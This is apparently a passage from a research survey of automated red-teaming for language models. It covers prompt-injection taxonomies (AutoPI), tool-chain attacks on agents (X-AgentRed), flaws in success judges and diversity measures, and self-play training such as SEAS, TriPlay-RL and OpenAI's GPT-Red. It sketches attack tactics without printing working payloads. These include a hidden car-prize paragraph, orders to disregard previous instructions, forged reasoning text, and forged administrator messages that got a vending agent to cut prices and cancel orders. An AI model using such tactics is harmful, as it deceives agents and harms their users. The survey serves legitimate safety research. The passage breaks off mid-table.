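The two AutoPI versions show the trade-off most clearly because they share the same program and attacker model. The version that works through the taxonomy broke far fewer scenarios but found eleven more working techniques. CtH was at the opposite extreme, and more than 99 per cent of its successes included a claim of authority.

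These coverage figures could be circular, because AutoPI uses PIAtlas both to write its attacks and to measure variety. To reduce this risk, a separate model labelled every successful injection from its text alone, without knowing which attacker wrote it. AutoPI's lead shrinks when each attacker contributes the same number of successes. With 98 each, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques and PIMiner covered 20.4.

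*AutoPI* also compares the texts' embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy. Across all scenarios, AutoPI's and PIMiner's texts were about equally varied under one embedding model, and PIMiner's were more varied under another. Without the scenarios that the known attack could break by itself, AutoPI's texts were more varied under both models. So the taxonomy does seem to produce real variety, but a smaller advantage than 31 against 22 suggests.

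The labels also show roughly how often a language model writes the kind of attack it was asked for. In the first pass through the taxonomy, 78 per cent of the successful attacks contained the intended technique. If Rainbow Teaming's mutator was about as reliable, a fair number of its prompts were in the wrong cells.

The results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a well-defended target, are much less informative because the differences between methods come from very few prompts. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios and covered nine techniques, CtH broke 5 and covered seven, and the known attack alone broke 4.

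### A map of tools

An AI agent can also cause harm by combining individually harmless actions. It might copy a file into a shared folder and later send the folder's link to a client, without noticing that the file was confidential. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) searches for such combinations with a map of the agent's tools.

The map is a graph whose nodes are 914 tools from 30 simulated services, such as email and calendars. A language model reads each tool's description and lists what the tool needs, what it changes and what harm it could cause. The program links one tool to another if the first can supply something the second needs. For instance, a tool that creates a document links to a tool that shares one.

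To build a test, the program chooses a type of harm and a tool that could cause it, then follows links backwards through the graph to find a sequence of up to 12 tools that leads to that tool. A language model turns the sequence into a realistic situation with an innocent request from the user. If the agent causes harm, the program swaps some of the less important tools for their neighbours on the graph and tries again. If the agent gets stuck at a tool, the program corrects its list of what that tool needs and rebuilds the earlier steps.

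Jung and colleagues compared this with STAC and TRACE, two methods that rely more on a language model to generate the sequences. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Method | Harmful scenarios (%) | Tools used at least once (%) | Average tool calls per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-AgentRed | 19.2 | 41.5 | 23.2 |
| STAC | 10.5 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
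| TRACE | 2.7 | 23.7 | 3.3 |

The coverage figure counts every tool that the agent used, whether or not the scenario led to harm. X-AgentRed's scenarios also involved about three times as many tool calls as STAC's, so they would probably have reached more tools even without a better map. Jung and colleagues note that they measured structural diversity, not distinct causes of failure. For example, two sequences with no tools in common could both succeed because the agent never checks who is allowed to see a file. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so it isn't clear how much the figures would vary between runs.

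### Axes that someone chose

The main objection to all of these methods is that they find variety only along the axes someone chose for the map. Anthropic's crowdworkers never tried to get harmful code from the models they attacked. A map with no category for code would have had the same gap, and filling the whole archive would not have revealed it. Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. both list fixed categories among the limitations of their methods.

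People can easily extend the map. AutoPI reads its taxonomy from a file, and Rainbow Teaming needed only new features and a new judge to search for trivia questions. But each new feature multiplies the number of cells, so a third feature with ten values would give Rainbow Teaming 1,000 cells instead of 100. AutoPI tries one sub-technique at a time, although human-written injections typically combine about three techniques. Its 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 triples, far too many to try on every scenario. Extending the map also helps only with attacks that somebody has already thought of.

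Hedayatian and Nikolaidis avoid the multiplying cells by removing the grid. They treat each solution as a lamp that lights up the area around it, and define the brightness at any point b on the map as

v(b) = max (over all solutions n) f_n × exp(−‖b − b_n‖² / 2σ²)

Here f_n is the fitness of solution n, b_n is its position, and σ determines how far its light spreads. The search tries to maximise the total brightness, which is higher when good solutions are far apart. The method was tested on images and mathematical functions rather than prompts. It makes maps with many features more practical, but someone still has to choose the features.

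*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into species based on their text instead of using a predefined grid. The program still needs a rule for when two texts are similar enough to belong to the same species, and that rule determines what kind of variety it can detect.

Every method that seeks variety has to define it. One alternative to a map is to use distances between embeddings, but people can't interpret these directly, and *AutoPI* notes that attackers can inflate them by changing case or adding irrelevant opening words. Named categories are easier to inspect, and developers can point out any they think are missing. That is a good reason to use a map, though any particular map may still be incomplete.

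X-AgentRed addresses the objection more directly, because most of its map comes from the system under test. When a product gains a new service, its tools join the graph without anyone imagining an attack that uses them. But people still chose the ten types of harm, and the language model that decides which tools to link can miss connections.

The evidence is mixed on whether searching along the chosen axes also produces variety in other respects. Rainbow Teaming's prompts were more varied in wording than PAIR's, but without the similarity filter the archive became repetitive while still covering the grid. AutoPI's clear lead in variety of techniques mostly disappeared when variety was measured with embeddings across all scenarios. AutoPI has run with only one taxonomy so far, so nobody knows how many of the same weaknesses it would find with a different one.

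## How are success and diversity measured, and how can the measures mislead?

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported a success rate, while only 11 measured attack diversity. Programs normally calculate both, and the errors in these measurements are large enough to change which attack or model looks better.

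### How judges decide

The simplest judge searches for stock phrases. Zou and colleagues counted a GCG attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Wan and colleagues tested a version of this list with 37 entries, including "I'm sorry" and "is not". This rule counts "You have won a car, and this is not a joke" as a refusal because it contains "is not", and it counts an ordinary summary of a page about roses as a successful attack. Other phrase-matching judges search for signs of compliance. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes one that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

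A classifier is trained on labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe, often by category of harm. It takes little computing power to run, but it can miss harms outside its categories. OpenAI's Moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successful attacks it missed in Wan and colleagues' test were requests for misinformation such as fake news. The tool also classifies the reply without the request. Of the 34 Llama 3 replies it wrongly flagged, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

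A tester can change the criteria a prompted language model applies by rewriting its instructions, without retraining it. The verdict depends on those instructions and on how the tester turns scores into a yes or no. One GPT-4o judge in the same test scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6 per cent, and counting only the maximum score gave 1.3 per cent.

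Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 replies, which came from GCG attacks on two Llama models. One of the researchers also labelled every reply and found 48 successes. The table shows six of the judges, and its last column can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | Failures flagged, out of 992 | Flagged replies that were real successes (%) |
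|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22 |
| GPT-4o, five-point scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 67 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 83 |

Overall agreement would hide most of these differences. A judge that labelled every reply a failed attack would have agreed with the human labels 95 per cent of the time. All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 replies, but they disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 real successes.

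Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In one case, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as a parody. Under the human labeling rules, fake news had to be plausibly harmful to count as a success, but hacking instructions counted even if they wouldn't work. Another annotator could reasonably have chosen different rules. Most papers don't state their rules for such cases. Only five of the 76 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

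### Checking judges against people

The usual defence of an automated judge is that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Samvelyan and colleagues checked this for Rainbow Teaming by having four of their own team label 100 pairs of prompts and replies. People agreed with each other 83 per cent of the time, with GPT-4 81 per cent of the time, and with Llama Guard 78 per cent of the time.

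Much of the agreement behind these almost equal figures would happen by chance. The annotators counted about 70 per cent of the replies as unsafe, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 58 per cent of the time. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.60 between people, 0.56 between people and GPT-4, and 0.44 between people and Llama Guard. GPT-4 therefore looks like a fair substitute for one of these annotators, and Llama Guard a weaker one, though 100 pairs are too few to be sure. The substitution worked less well in a separate cybersecurity test, where the automated judge counted every prompt in the archives as a success and human experts counted between 80 and 94 per cent.

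A more recent check found errors mostly in the other direction, with successful attacks judged as failures. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared red teamers' labels for 600 jailbreak attempts with the verdicts of a judge that combines three evaluators. The labels and verdicts agreed on 89 per cent of the attempts. The judge counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes but missed 23.6 per cent of the successes, including a third of those in biology. The red teamers weren't experts in these subjects, so some of their labels may be wrong.

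Judging is easier when a successful attack leaves a trace, such as a file that an AI agent has sent to a stranger. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) used two judges that looked for such traces in the record of the agent's actions. In samples with equal numbers of reported successes and failures, the judges agreed with a manual check 94 and 98 per cent of the time. Every error was a false success, so about 12 and 4 per cent of the successes they reported weren't real.

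### Using the same judge for everyone

Two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, each specified a single judge so that researchers could compare results across papers. StrongREJECT was also designed to stop judges from rewarding "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model doesn't refuse but gives the attacker nothing useful.

A shared judge removes one source of confusion, but Chouldechova and colleagues show that it can still make equally safe systems look different. If the true success rate is α, and the judge flags a share t of real successes and a share f of failures, the expected reported rate is

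t × α + f × (1 − α)

Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. On the first system, the judge counts 76 per cent of real successes and 16 per cent of failed attacks as successes, so the reported success rate is 46 per cent. On the second, it counts 90 per cent of real successes and 30 per cent of failed attacks as successes, so the reported rate is 60 per cent. The reported rates differ despite the judge's equal accuracy because it makes a different mix of errors on each system's replies.

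Wan and colleagues found a case in which the choice of judge changed which model appeared safer. By their labels, GCG succeeded about equally often against Llama 2 (4.2 per cent) and Llama 3 (5.0 per cent). Llama 3 looked safer under the HarmBench classifier, which put the rates at 4.4 per cent for Llama 2 and 1.9 per cent for Llama 3, but more vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation, which put them at 3.5 and 7.7 per cent.

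### When real successes are rare

False alarms matter most when attacks rarely work. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 prompts to a well-defended target, and 1 per cent truly succeed. The judge catches 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the failures as successes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Failures | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
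| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged prompts, or about 15 per cent, are real successes. The reported success rate is 5.9 per cent, nearly six times the true one. In general, if π is the true success rate, the share of flagged prompts that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When the same judge scores a target that fails half the time, this share is 95 per cent. A judge that works well on a weak model can therefore be nearly useless on a strong one.

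If 1 per cent of all prompts succeeded, about 25 per cent of those flagged as successes would be real successes, given the error rates in *AI Security Leaderboard*. *Agentic Security* estimates very roughly that phrase matchers catch 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flag 30 per cent of harmless replies from modern models. With those rates and the same 1 per cent success rate, only 3 per cent of the flagged prompts would be real successes.

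Running a second judge on the flagged prompts can remove false successes, but it removes fewer when both judges make the same mistakes, as they often do in practice. If the second judge had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the 90 real successes and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77 per cent of the remaining prompts would be real.

The best evidence that automated judges can mislabel replies comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The study collected replies from four open models under five kinds of attack, kept those that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 were harmful, so 78 per cent were false alarms. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) Four other judges did only slightly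 better than chance on a balanced subset. One judge's accuracy fell from 54 to 17 per cent on replies that all the other judges got wrong. Wrong human labels would produce the same pattern, although a review of 90 labelling assignments found 95 per cent agreement.

The "coin flip" in the title applies only to replies that one judge had already flagged. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so it is weak evidence of how accurate judges are over a whole run. But success rates count flagged replies, so the result still casts doubt on the reported rates.

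### Why a search exploits its judge

A search keeps whatever its judge scores highly, including the judge's mistakes. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes small random changes to the characters in a prompt and tries again, up to 10,000 times per request. If the target never complied but the judge wrongly marked one reply in a thousand as a success, 10,000 tries would still produce ten false successes on average.

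In the paper's example with the small model Gemma 3 1B, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were real successes. This correction is rough because they didn't label the replies the judge hadn't flagged, so they couldn't count the successes it missed.

An attacker that revises its prompts can exploit the judge more directly. In the rose page example, the judge could mistake a warning about a fake prize notice for a success. If it scores such a warning 0.9, the search will produce more paragraphs that provoke warnings, and the score will do little to steer it towards one that deceives the user. Rainbow Teaming had a similar problem when it selected prompts by Llama Guard's score. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human readers didn't find the replies clearly more harmful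 as the attacks went on optimising.

A judge that wasn't used in the search gives a better count of successes, provided it doesn't share the first judge's mistakes. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22 per cent of flagged replies are real successes and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is real rises from 22 per cent with one reply to 92 per cent with ten, though a person still has to read the replies to find the real ones.

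### One try or a hundred

Even with a perfect judge, the success rate depends on whether it measures the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals achieved at least once. A prompt that works 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of working at least once in 100 attempts. The 2 per cent figure applies to someone who tries once, and the 87 per cent figure applies to a persistent attacker who tries 100 times.

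Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that compared success rates based on different numbers of replies. It reported that its own method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to Llama 2 13B and GCG on 31 per cent. But its method got 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising, while GCG got one. Chouldechova and colleagues then tried harmful requests on the smaller Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak. They sampled 50 replies to each, with the randomness set very high, and got at least one success on 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had a reported rate of 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different judge. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may therefore come from repeated sampling.

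Repeated attempts also make false successes more likely. If a judge wrongly marks 5 per cent of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, 100 failed attempts at a request have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one false success.

Measured success also depends on the list of requests. In the set of 160 that Chouldechova and colleagues used, some "harmful" requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied, so a model that answers the other nine hasn't necessarily failed.

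### Measuring variety in wording

Self-BLEU is the most common diversity measure in the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, although only eight used it. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, credits Self-BLEU to a 2018 paper by Yaoming Zhu and colleagues. The program scores each text against all the others and takes the average:

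Self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σ BLEU(text i, all the other texts)

A set of identical sentences scores 1 and a set of completely different ones scores 0, as *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) puts it.

Take the two instructions "Tell the reader that they have won a car" and "Tell the reader that they have won a holiday". Each has nine words, of which eight also appear in the other. They share seven of their eight two-word sequences, six of their seven three-word sequences and five of their six four-word sequences. BLEU usually takes the geometric mean of these four fractions:

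(8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6)^(1/4) = (5/9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

Self-BLEU tends to rise with the size of the set, because every extra text is another chance to find a match. Comparing the score of 100 prompts with that of 10,000 is therefore biased against the larger set. Random strings of words would also be rated as very diverse, so the measure means little unless it covers only prompts that worked.

Other measures of wording can at least confirm a large difference in diversity. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter, Self-BLEU nearly doubled, and the archive's compression ratio, which is higher for repetitive text, rose from 3.1 to 6.4. Two other measures of similarity also rose.

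### Measuring variety in meaning

Embedding distance is meant to detect paraphrases. It is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of two prompts' embeddings, so the distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Averaging this distance over all pairs gives a diversity score for the set.

Embedding distance increases with any difference in meaning, including a change of subject. Wang and colleagues point out that more diverse embeddings don't necessarily bring more diverse attack styles or risk categories. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* partly avoids this problem by comparing only attacks with the same goal. It then divides the average distance by its value before training, so a ratio of 1 means no loss of variety. In one run, the ratio was 0.98 after nine training updates and 0.64 after 24. The ratio is easier to interpret than a raw distance, but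 it still doesn't distinguish a new tactic from a new choice of detail.

### Counting categories and tactics

Coverage is the share of listed categories in which the search found at least one success. It is easy to understand, but a category with a single lucky success counts as much as one with fifty. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for testing AI agents against prompt injection, therefore also measures how evenly successes are spread. It does this separately for the consequence of the attack, the method and the place where the attacker hid the text.

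The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories. It equals 1 − Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of successes in category k. Normalised entropy is −Σ p_k log p_k divided by the logarithm of the number of categories. It reaches 1 when all categories are equally common. Suppose a search for the car announcement has ten possible formats and finds 100 successes.

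| How the successes are spread | Coverage (%) | Gini–Simpson index | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 letters and one of each other format | 100 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 20 in each of five formats | 50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The first set has twice the coverage of the second, but most testers would learn more from the second. *ASPIRE* reports both the Gini–Simpson index and normalised entropy because a few stray hits in rare categories barely raise the first, while the other is lower when a search leaves many categories empty.

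Tactic-level measures are meant to isolate the part of a prompt that makes it work. Beutel and colleagues removed the subject from each embedding and compared what was left, and AutoPI had a separate model label the technique in every successful injection. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) compares changes instead of whole prompts. One of its scores measures how much the differences between successful prompts and their seed prompts vary. This is closer to what a tester wants to know, but a change that accompanied a success didn't necessarily cause it. To find out, the tester would have to undo the change and rerun the attack.

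Each of these measures can misread a pair of prompts.

| Measure | First prompt | Second prompt | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | "End the quiz by saying the reader has won a car." | "Finish our trivia game with news of somebody's free automobile." | Scores as varied, but the trick is the same |
| Self-BLEU | "Tell the reader that they have won a car." | "Never tell the reader that they have won a car." | Scores as repetitive, but the requests are opposites |
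| Embedding distance | A quiz about roses that ends with a car prize | A quiz about tax law that ends with advice to exercise | Probably scores as varied, because only the subject has changed |
| Category coverage | A letter from the garden club about the car | A memo from the garden club about the car | Counts as two formats, but the target is fooled in the same way |
| Change from the seed prompt | The car quiz with an added sentence about the weather | The car quiz with an added sentence about football | Scores as two different changes, but neither helped |

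### Grouping prompts into species

Some evolutionary searches use a similarity measure to decide which prompts survive, so the measure's faults affect the search. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) introduced ToxSearch-S, which sorts prompts into species, each led by its highest-scoring member. A new prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the leader. Otherwise it goes into a reserve pool, where it can help form a new species. The program limits the size of each species and stops breeding from those that no longer improve, which keeps one successful species from taking over.

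ToxSearch-S groups prompts into species, largely by a distance measure that gives a weight of 0.7 to the distance between two prompts' embeddings and 0.3 to the difference between the replies' scores on eight attributes, such as toxicity. In five runs against Llama 3.1 8B, the highest toxicity score was about 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the same search without species, and the prompts covered more topics. Shelar and Desell also report that the species were well separated, with leaders about twice as far from each other as members of the same species. That is weak evidence of real variety, because the program had used much the same distance to form the species.

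A November 2026 study by the same two researchers, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tests how much the result depends on the way prompts are grouped. It compares embedding distance with a second similarity measure, which uses a model to estimate whether one text implies another and treats two prompts as close only if each implies the other.

The study combines each measure with two grouping methods. The leader method resembles the one in ToxSearch-S. The chain method, a form of the clustering algorithm DBSCAN, joins prompts through a series of close neighbours. It could link a letter about a car to a letter about exercise, and that second letter to an exercise timetable, putting all three in one species. Shelar and Desell first applied all four combinations to the same 3,139 stored prompts.

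| Similarity measure | Grouping method | Species | Grouped prompts in the largest species (%) | Off-topic members (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 356 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Embeddings | Chain | 167 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Mutual implication | Leader | 463 | 2 | 6.6 |
| Mutual implication | Chain | 10 | 96 | 80.6 |

The same prompts form anywhere from 10 to 463 species depending on how they are grouped, so a species count is a poor measure of variety unless the grouping stays the same.

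They then ran the full search ten times with each combination and ten times without species, using 2,000 evaluations per run. A moderation classifier scored the replies from 0 to 1. The median score for a run's 50 best prompts was 0.80 for both chain versions, 0.69 and 0.63 for the leader versions, and 0.60 without species. However, the runs varied so much that no method was reliably better. The 95 per cent interval for the chain method's advantage ran from −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and from −0.004 to 0.32 with mutual implication.

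The top prompts also became less varied in every configuration as the search went on, and neither method of grouping prompts into species consistently slowed the decline.

The two chain versions reached the same median score with very different populations. Among prompts scoring above 0.9, the version with embeddings had about 21 species, covering 20 topics. The version with mutual implication had 70 ungrouped prompts, including 34 associated with a single starting prompt, and covered seven topics. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting scores, population structure, variety of meaning and topic coverage together. Their experiment used one target model and one classifier, but the advice seems sound for any search of this kind.

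### Measures for diagnosis and for training data

Coverage of named categories is the best measure for a tester who wants to know which kinds of failure a model has. An empty category gives the tester something specific to investigate, and the number of confirmed successes in each category shows whether a result depends on one lucky success. Success rates should be given per attempt or with the number of tries. Self-BLEU and embedding distance are much less useful for this purpose because neither identifies a failure.

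For diagnosis, the judge should miss as few successes as possible, because people can check the replies it flags but will rarely see the rest. Llama Guard 3 would have been a good first filter in Wan and colleagues' test. It missed only three successes and would have cut the number of replies to read from 1,040 to 65.

A judge that selects prompts for training data should raise few false alarms, because nobody will check tens of thousands of prompts by hand. If the judge mistakes harmless prompts for successful attacks, a developer may teach the model to refuse ordinary requests. Missed successes matter less, since the search can generate more prompts. The GPT-4o judge with written criteria would have been the better choice, because it raised eight false alarms while Llama Guard raised 20.

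Measures of wording are useful for training data because they can identify near-copies for removal with little compute. Embedding distance can then find paraphrases among the prompts for each goal, and tactic labels can show whether the remaining prompts all depend on one trick. If the attacker was trained with a novelty reward based on Self-BLEU or embeddings, the developer should check the finished set with a different measure, because the attacker may have learned to increase that reward without finding new attacks.

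## Do the generated prompts make models safer?

Once a search has found working attacks, the developer can train the target to resist them. For the web page about roses, a training example would contain the whole task, including the attacker's paragraph, and a good reply would be a summary that leaves out the car. The target shouldn't learn to refuse this task, because the user asked for something harmless.

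The developer can use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, as in other safety training. Another option is preference training, which takes a good and a bad reply to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to give the good one relative to the bad one.

Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system to attack its Gemini models, partly because searching by hand is slow and the models change quickly. SecurityWeek reports that the company then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on a large set of realistic scenarios containing injections from its automated red teaming. The model learned to ignore the hidden instructions and do what the user had asked. Adapting the attacks to Gemini 2.0's defences raised their success rate in 16 of 24 cases.

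### One round or many

The simplest approach is to collect attacks and train on them once. After one round, Llama 2 resisted nearly all of the Rainbow Teaming prompts held back for testing, but a new search still filled 39 per cent of its archive with working prompts.

A developer can instead keep training the attacker and the defender against each other, which researchers call self-play. Each round has four steps.

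1. The attacker writes an attack for a given scenario.
2. The defender tries to carry out its task with the attack in place.
3. The attacker earns a reward if the attack was valid and worked. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and, in the better designs, for still being useful.
4. Training updates both models, and the next round starts with the new versions.

Suppose a fake competition notice gets the car into the summary 80 per cent of the time and a reader's letter does so 30 per cent of the time. An attacker trained on success alone will learn to write notices. Once the defender has trained on enough of them, notices might work only 5 per cent of the time. Letters now succeed more often, so training shifts the attacker towards them. A stronger defender therefore has some of the same effect as a novelty reward.

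This works only if the attacker still writes a letter occasionally, because training can't reinforce something the attacker never produces. The defender could also lose its resistance to notices while it trains on letters. The attacker could then switch back to notices, and the cycle could repeat.

### SEAS and the moving target

*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) ran three rounds of this kind with two copies of Llama 3 8B, starting from the version without safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote five prompts from each of 5,000 sets of examples, and the target replied five times to each prompt, which made 125,000 replies. The classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled them. Preference training then moved the attacker towards prompts that had worked and the target towards safe replies.

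The success rate on a fixed set of about 2,000 test prompts fell from 62.2 to 7.0 per cent. But Diao and colleagues also tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

| Attacker | Original target | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| After round 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
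| After round 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
| After round 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

The final target fails 3 per cent of the time against the original attacker and 74 per cent of the time against the newest one, which it had never trained against. Some of the newest attacker's success may come from exploiting Llama Guard 2's mistakes, since the attacker was trained on that classifier's outputs. Even so, the target clearly became much better at resisting old attackers but is still not hard to attack.

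### Training the judge as well

In self-play, the attacker has many rounds in which to learn a fixed judge's mistakes. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore train the attacker, defender and judge models in turn.

The attacker starts from 200 harmful requests and nine ways of disguising them. It gets rewards for succeeding against several targets and for keeping the meaning of the original request, and a penalty for prompts that resemble its earlier successes in wording or meaning. The defender gets 1 for a reply that is safe and helpful, 0 for a plain refusal and −1 for an unsafe reply, so refusing everything doesn't maximize its reward. The judge learns to sort replies into the same three classes, using labels that a group of other models choose by majority vote.

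The largest attacker, with 14 billion parameters, raised its success rate against Qwen3-8B from 22 to 68 per cent over 16 rounds, as judged by a separate model, GPT-5.2. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the largest defender had fallen from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent on JailbreakBench and from 13.9 to 4.4 per cent on AIR-Bench, both public tests. Because other researchers wrote these tests, they are better evidence than the defender's record against its own training partner. But their prompts are fixed, and SEAS also did well on fixed prompts.

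The defenders kept their general abilities. On four tests of coding, science, mathematics and following instructions, the largest fall for any of the three model sizes was 2.2 points, and several scores rose. Tan and colleagues suspect that the reward for helpful replies prevented a decline, which is plausible. However, these tests contain few harmless requests that look harmful, so a model could refuse many more of those without losing points.

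It is less clear how much the judge improved. Its accuracy rose on a set of 3,000 examples, but the researchers had kept only those on which two automated labelling methods agreed. That probably removed many of the hard cases, which are the ones an attacker would exploit.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used self-play on a far larger scale. Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained it with roughly as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production GPT-5 model. They describe it as the largest documented safety training run.

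#### Scenarios and threat models

Most of the scenarios are ordinary training tasks with an attack added. The program starts a task, pauses it when the defender is about to read something, lets the attacker edit one part of that material, then resumes the task. The attacker might edit a web page, the body of an email, a calendar entry or a file in a code repository. In some scenarios the attacker has to produce an image, such as a receipt or an advertisement in a screenshot. OpenAI can therefore create new attack scenarios whenever it trains its models for new kinds of work.

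A threat model specifies what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. For indirect injections, GPT-Red can alter a single tool response or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace. Its goals include getting the defender to leak simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

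In the direct-injection scenarios, a higher-priority message sets rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. GPT-Red writes a lower-priority message to get the defender to break them. In the jailbreak scenarios, a judge scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The program rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

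GPT-Red can test drafts of an attack on the defender and revise them before it submits a final version. It can also write code that tests many variants at once. Only the final attack earns a reward. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack repeatedly worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when the attacker could make many queries.

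#### What happened during training

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would work on all of them. When they trained an attacker against nine fixed models, the attacks it found for one model didn't always work on the other eight, which is good evidence that it adapted to each target. The evidence that GPT-Red also varies its attacks on the same target is weaker, because researchers judged this by reading the attacks rather than measuring the variety.

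Smaller runs on direct injections followed the pattern self-play is supposed to produce. The attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist a tactic, and recovered when the attacker found another. Early attacks were blunt orders to disregard previous instructions. Later ones included text forged to look like the target's own reasoning, which the target treated as its own conclusions. Later attackers were also better against nearly every version of the defender, old or new, so the two models weren't just cycling through the same tactics and defenses.

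The same setup is the cleanest test of whether self-play helps the defender. The researchers trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could revise its drafts, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender (self-play). The self-play defender improved fastest and was the most robust by the end on direct injections from outside its training.

#### GPT-Red compared with people

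The best-known result uses scenarios from a public contest in which people tried to inject instructions into AI agents. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, while the human testers found one in 13 per cent. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but training doesn't account for all of it. GPT-5.5, with no training as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and did much better when it could test drafts. It also isn't clear that both sides had equal chances, because the research paper describes the measure as an average success rate, while the public account counts scenarios. Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general. The contest supplied the scenarios, and people may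 be better at thinking of new scenarios or new classes of attack.

A test in OpenAI's office was closer to a real attack. The company Andon Labs had built an AI agent that runs a vending machine there, talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by making a message look as if it came from an administrator.

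GPT-Red also attacked a coding agent in ten tasks that involved stealing data. An untrained GPT-5.5 with the same tools did about as well on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks that worked.

#### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, so GPT-5.6 did not take part in GPT-Red's self-play. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for several previous models, so OpenAI alternates between training the attacker and training the production model from one release to the next.

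OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. That rate is an average over all attempts, and an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

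The results vary a good deal with the test.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
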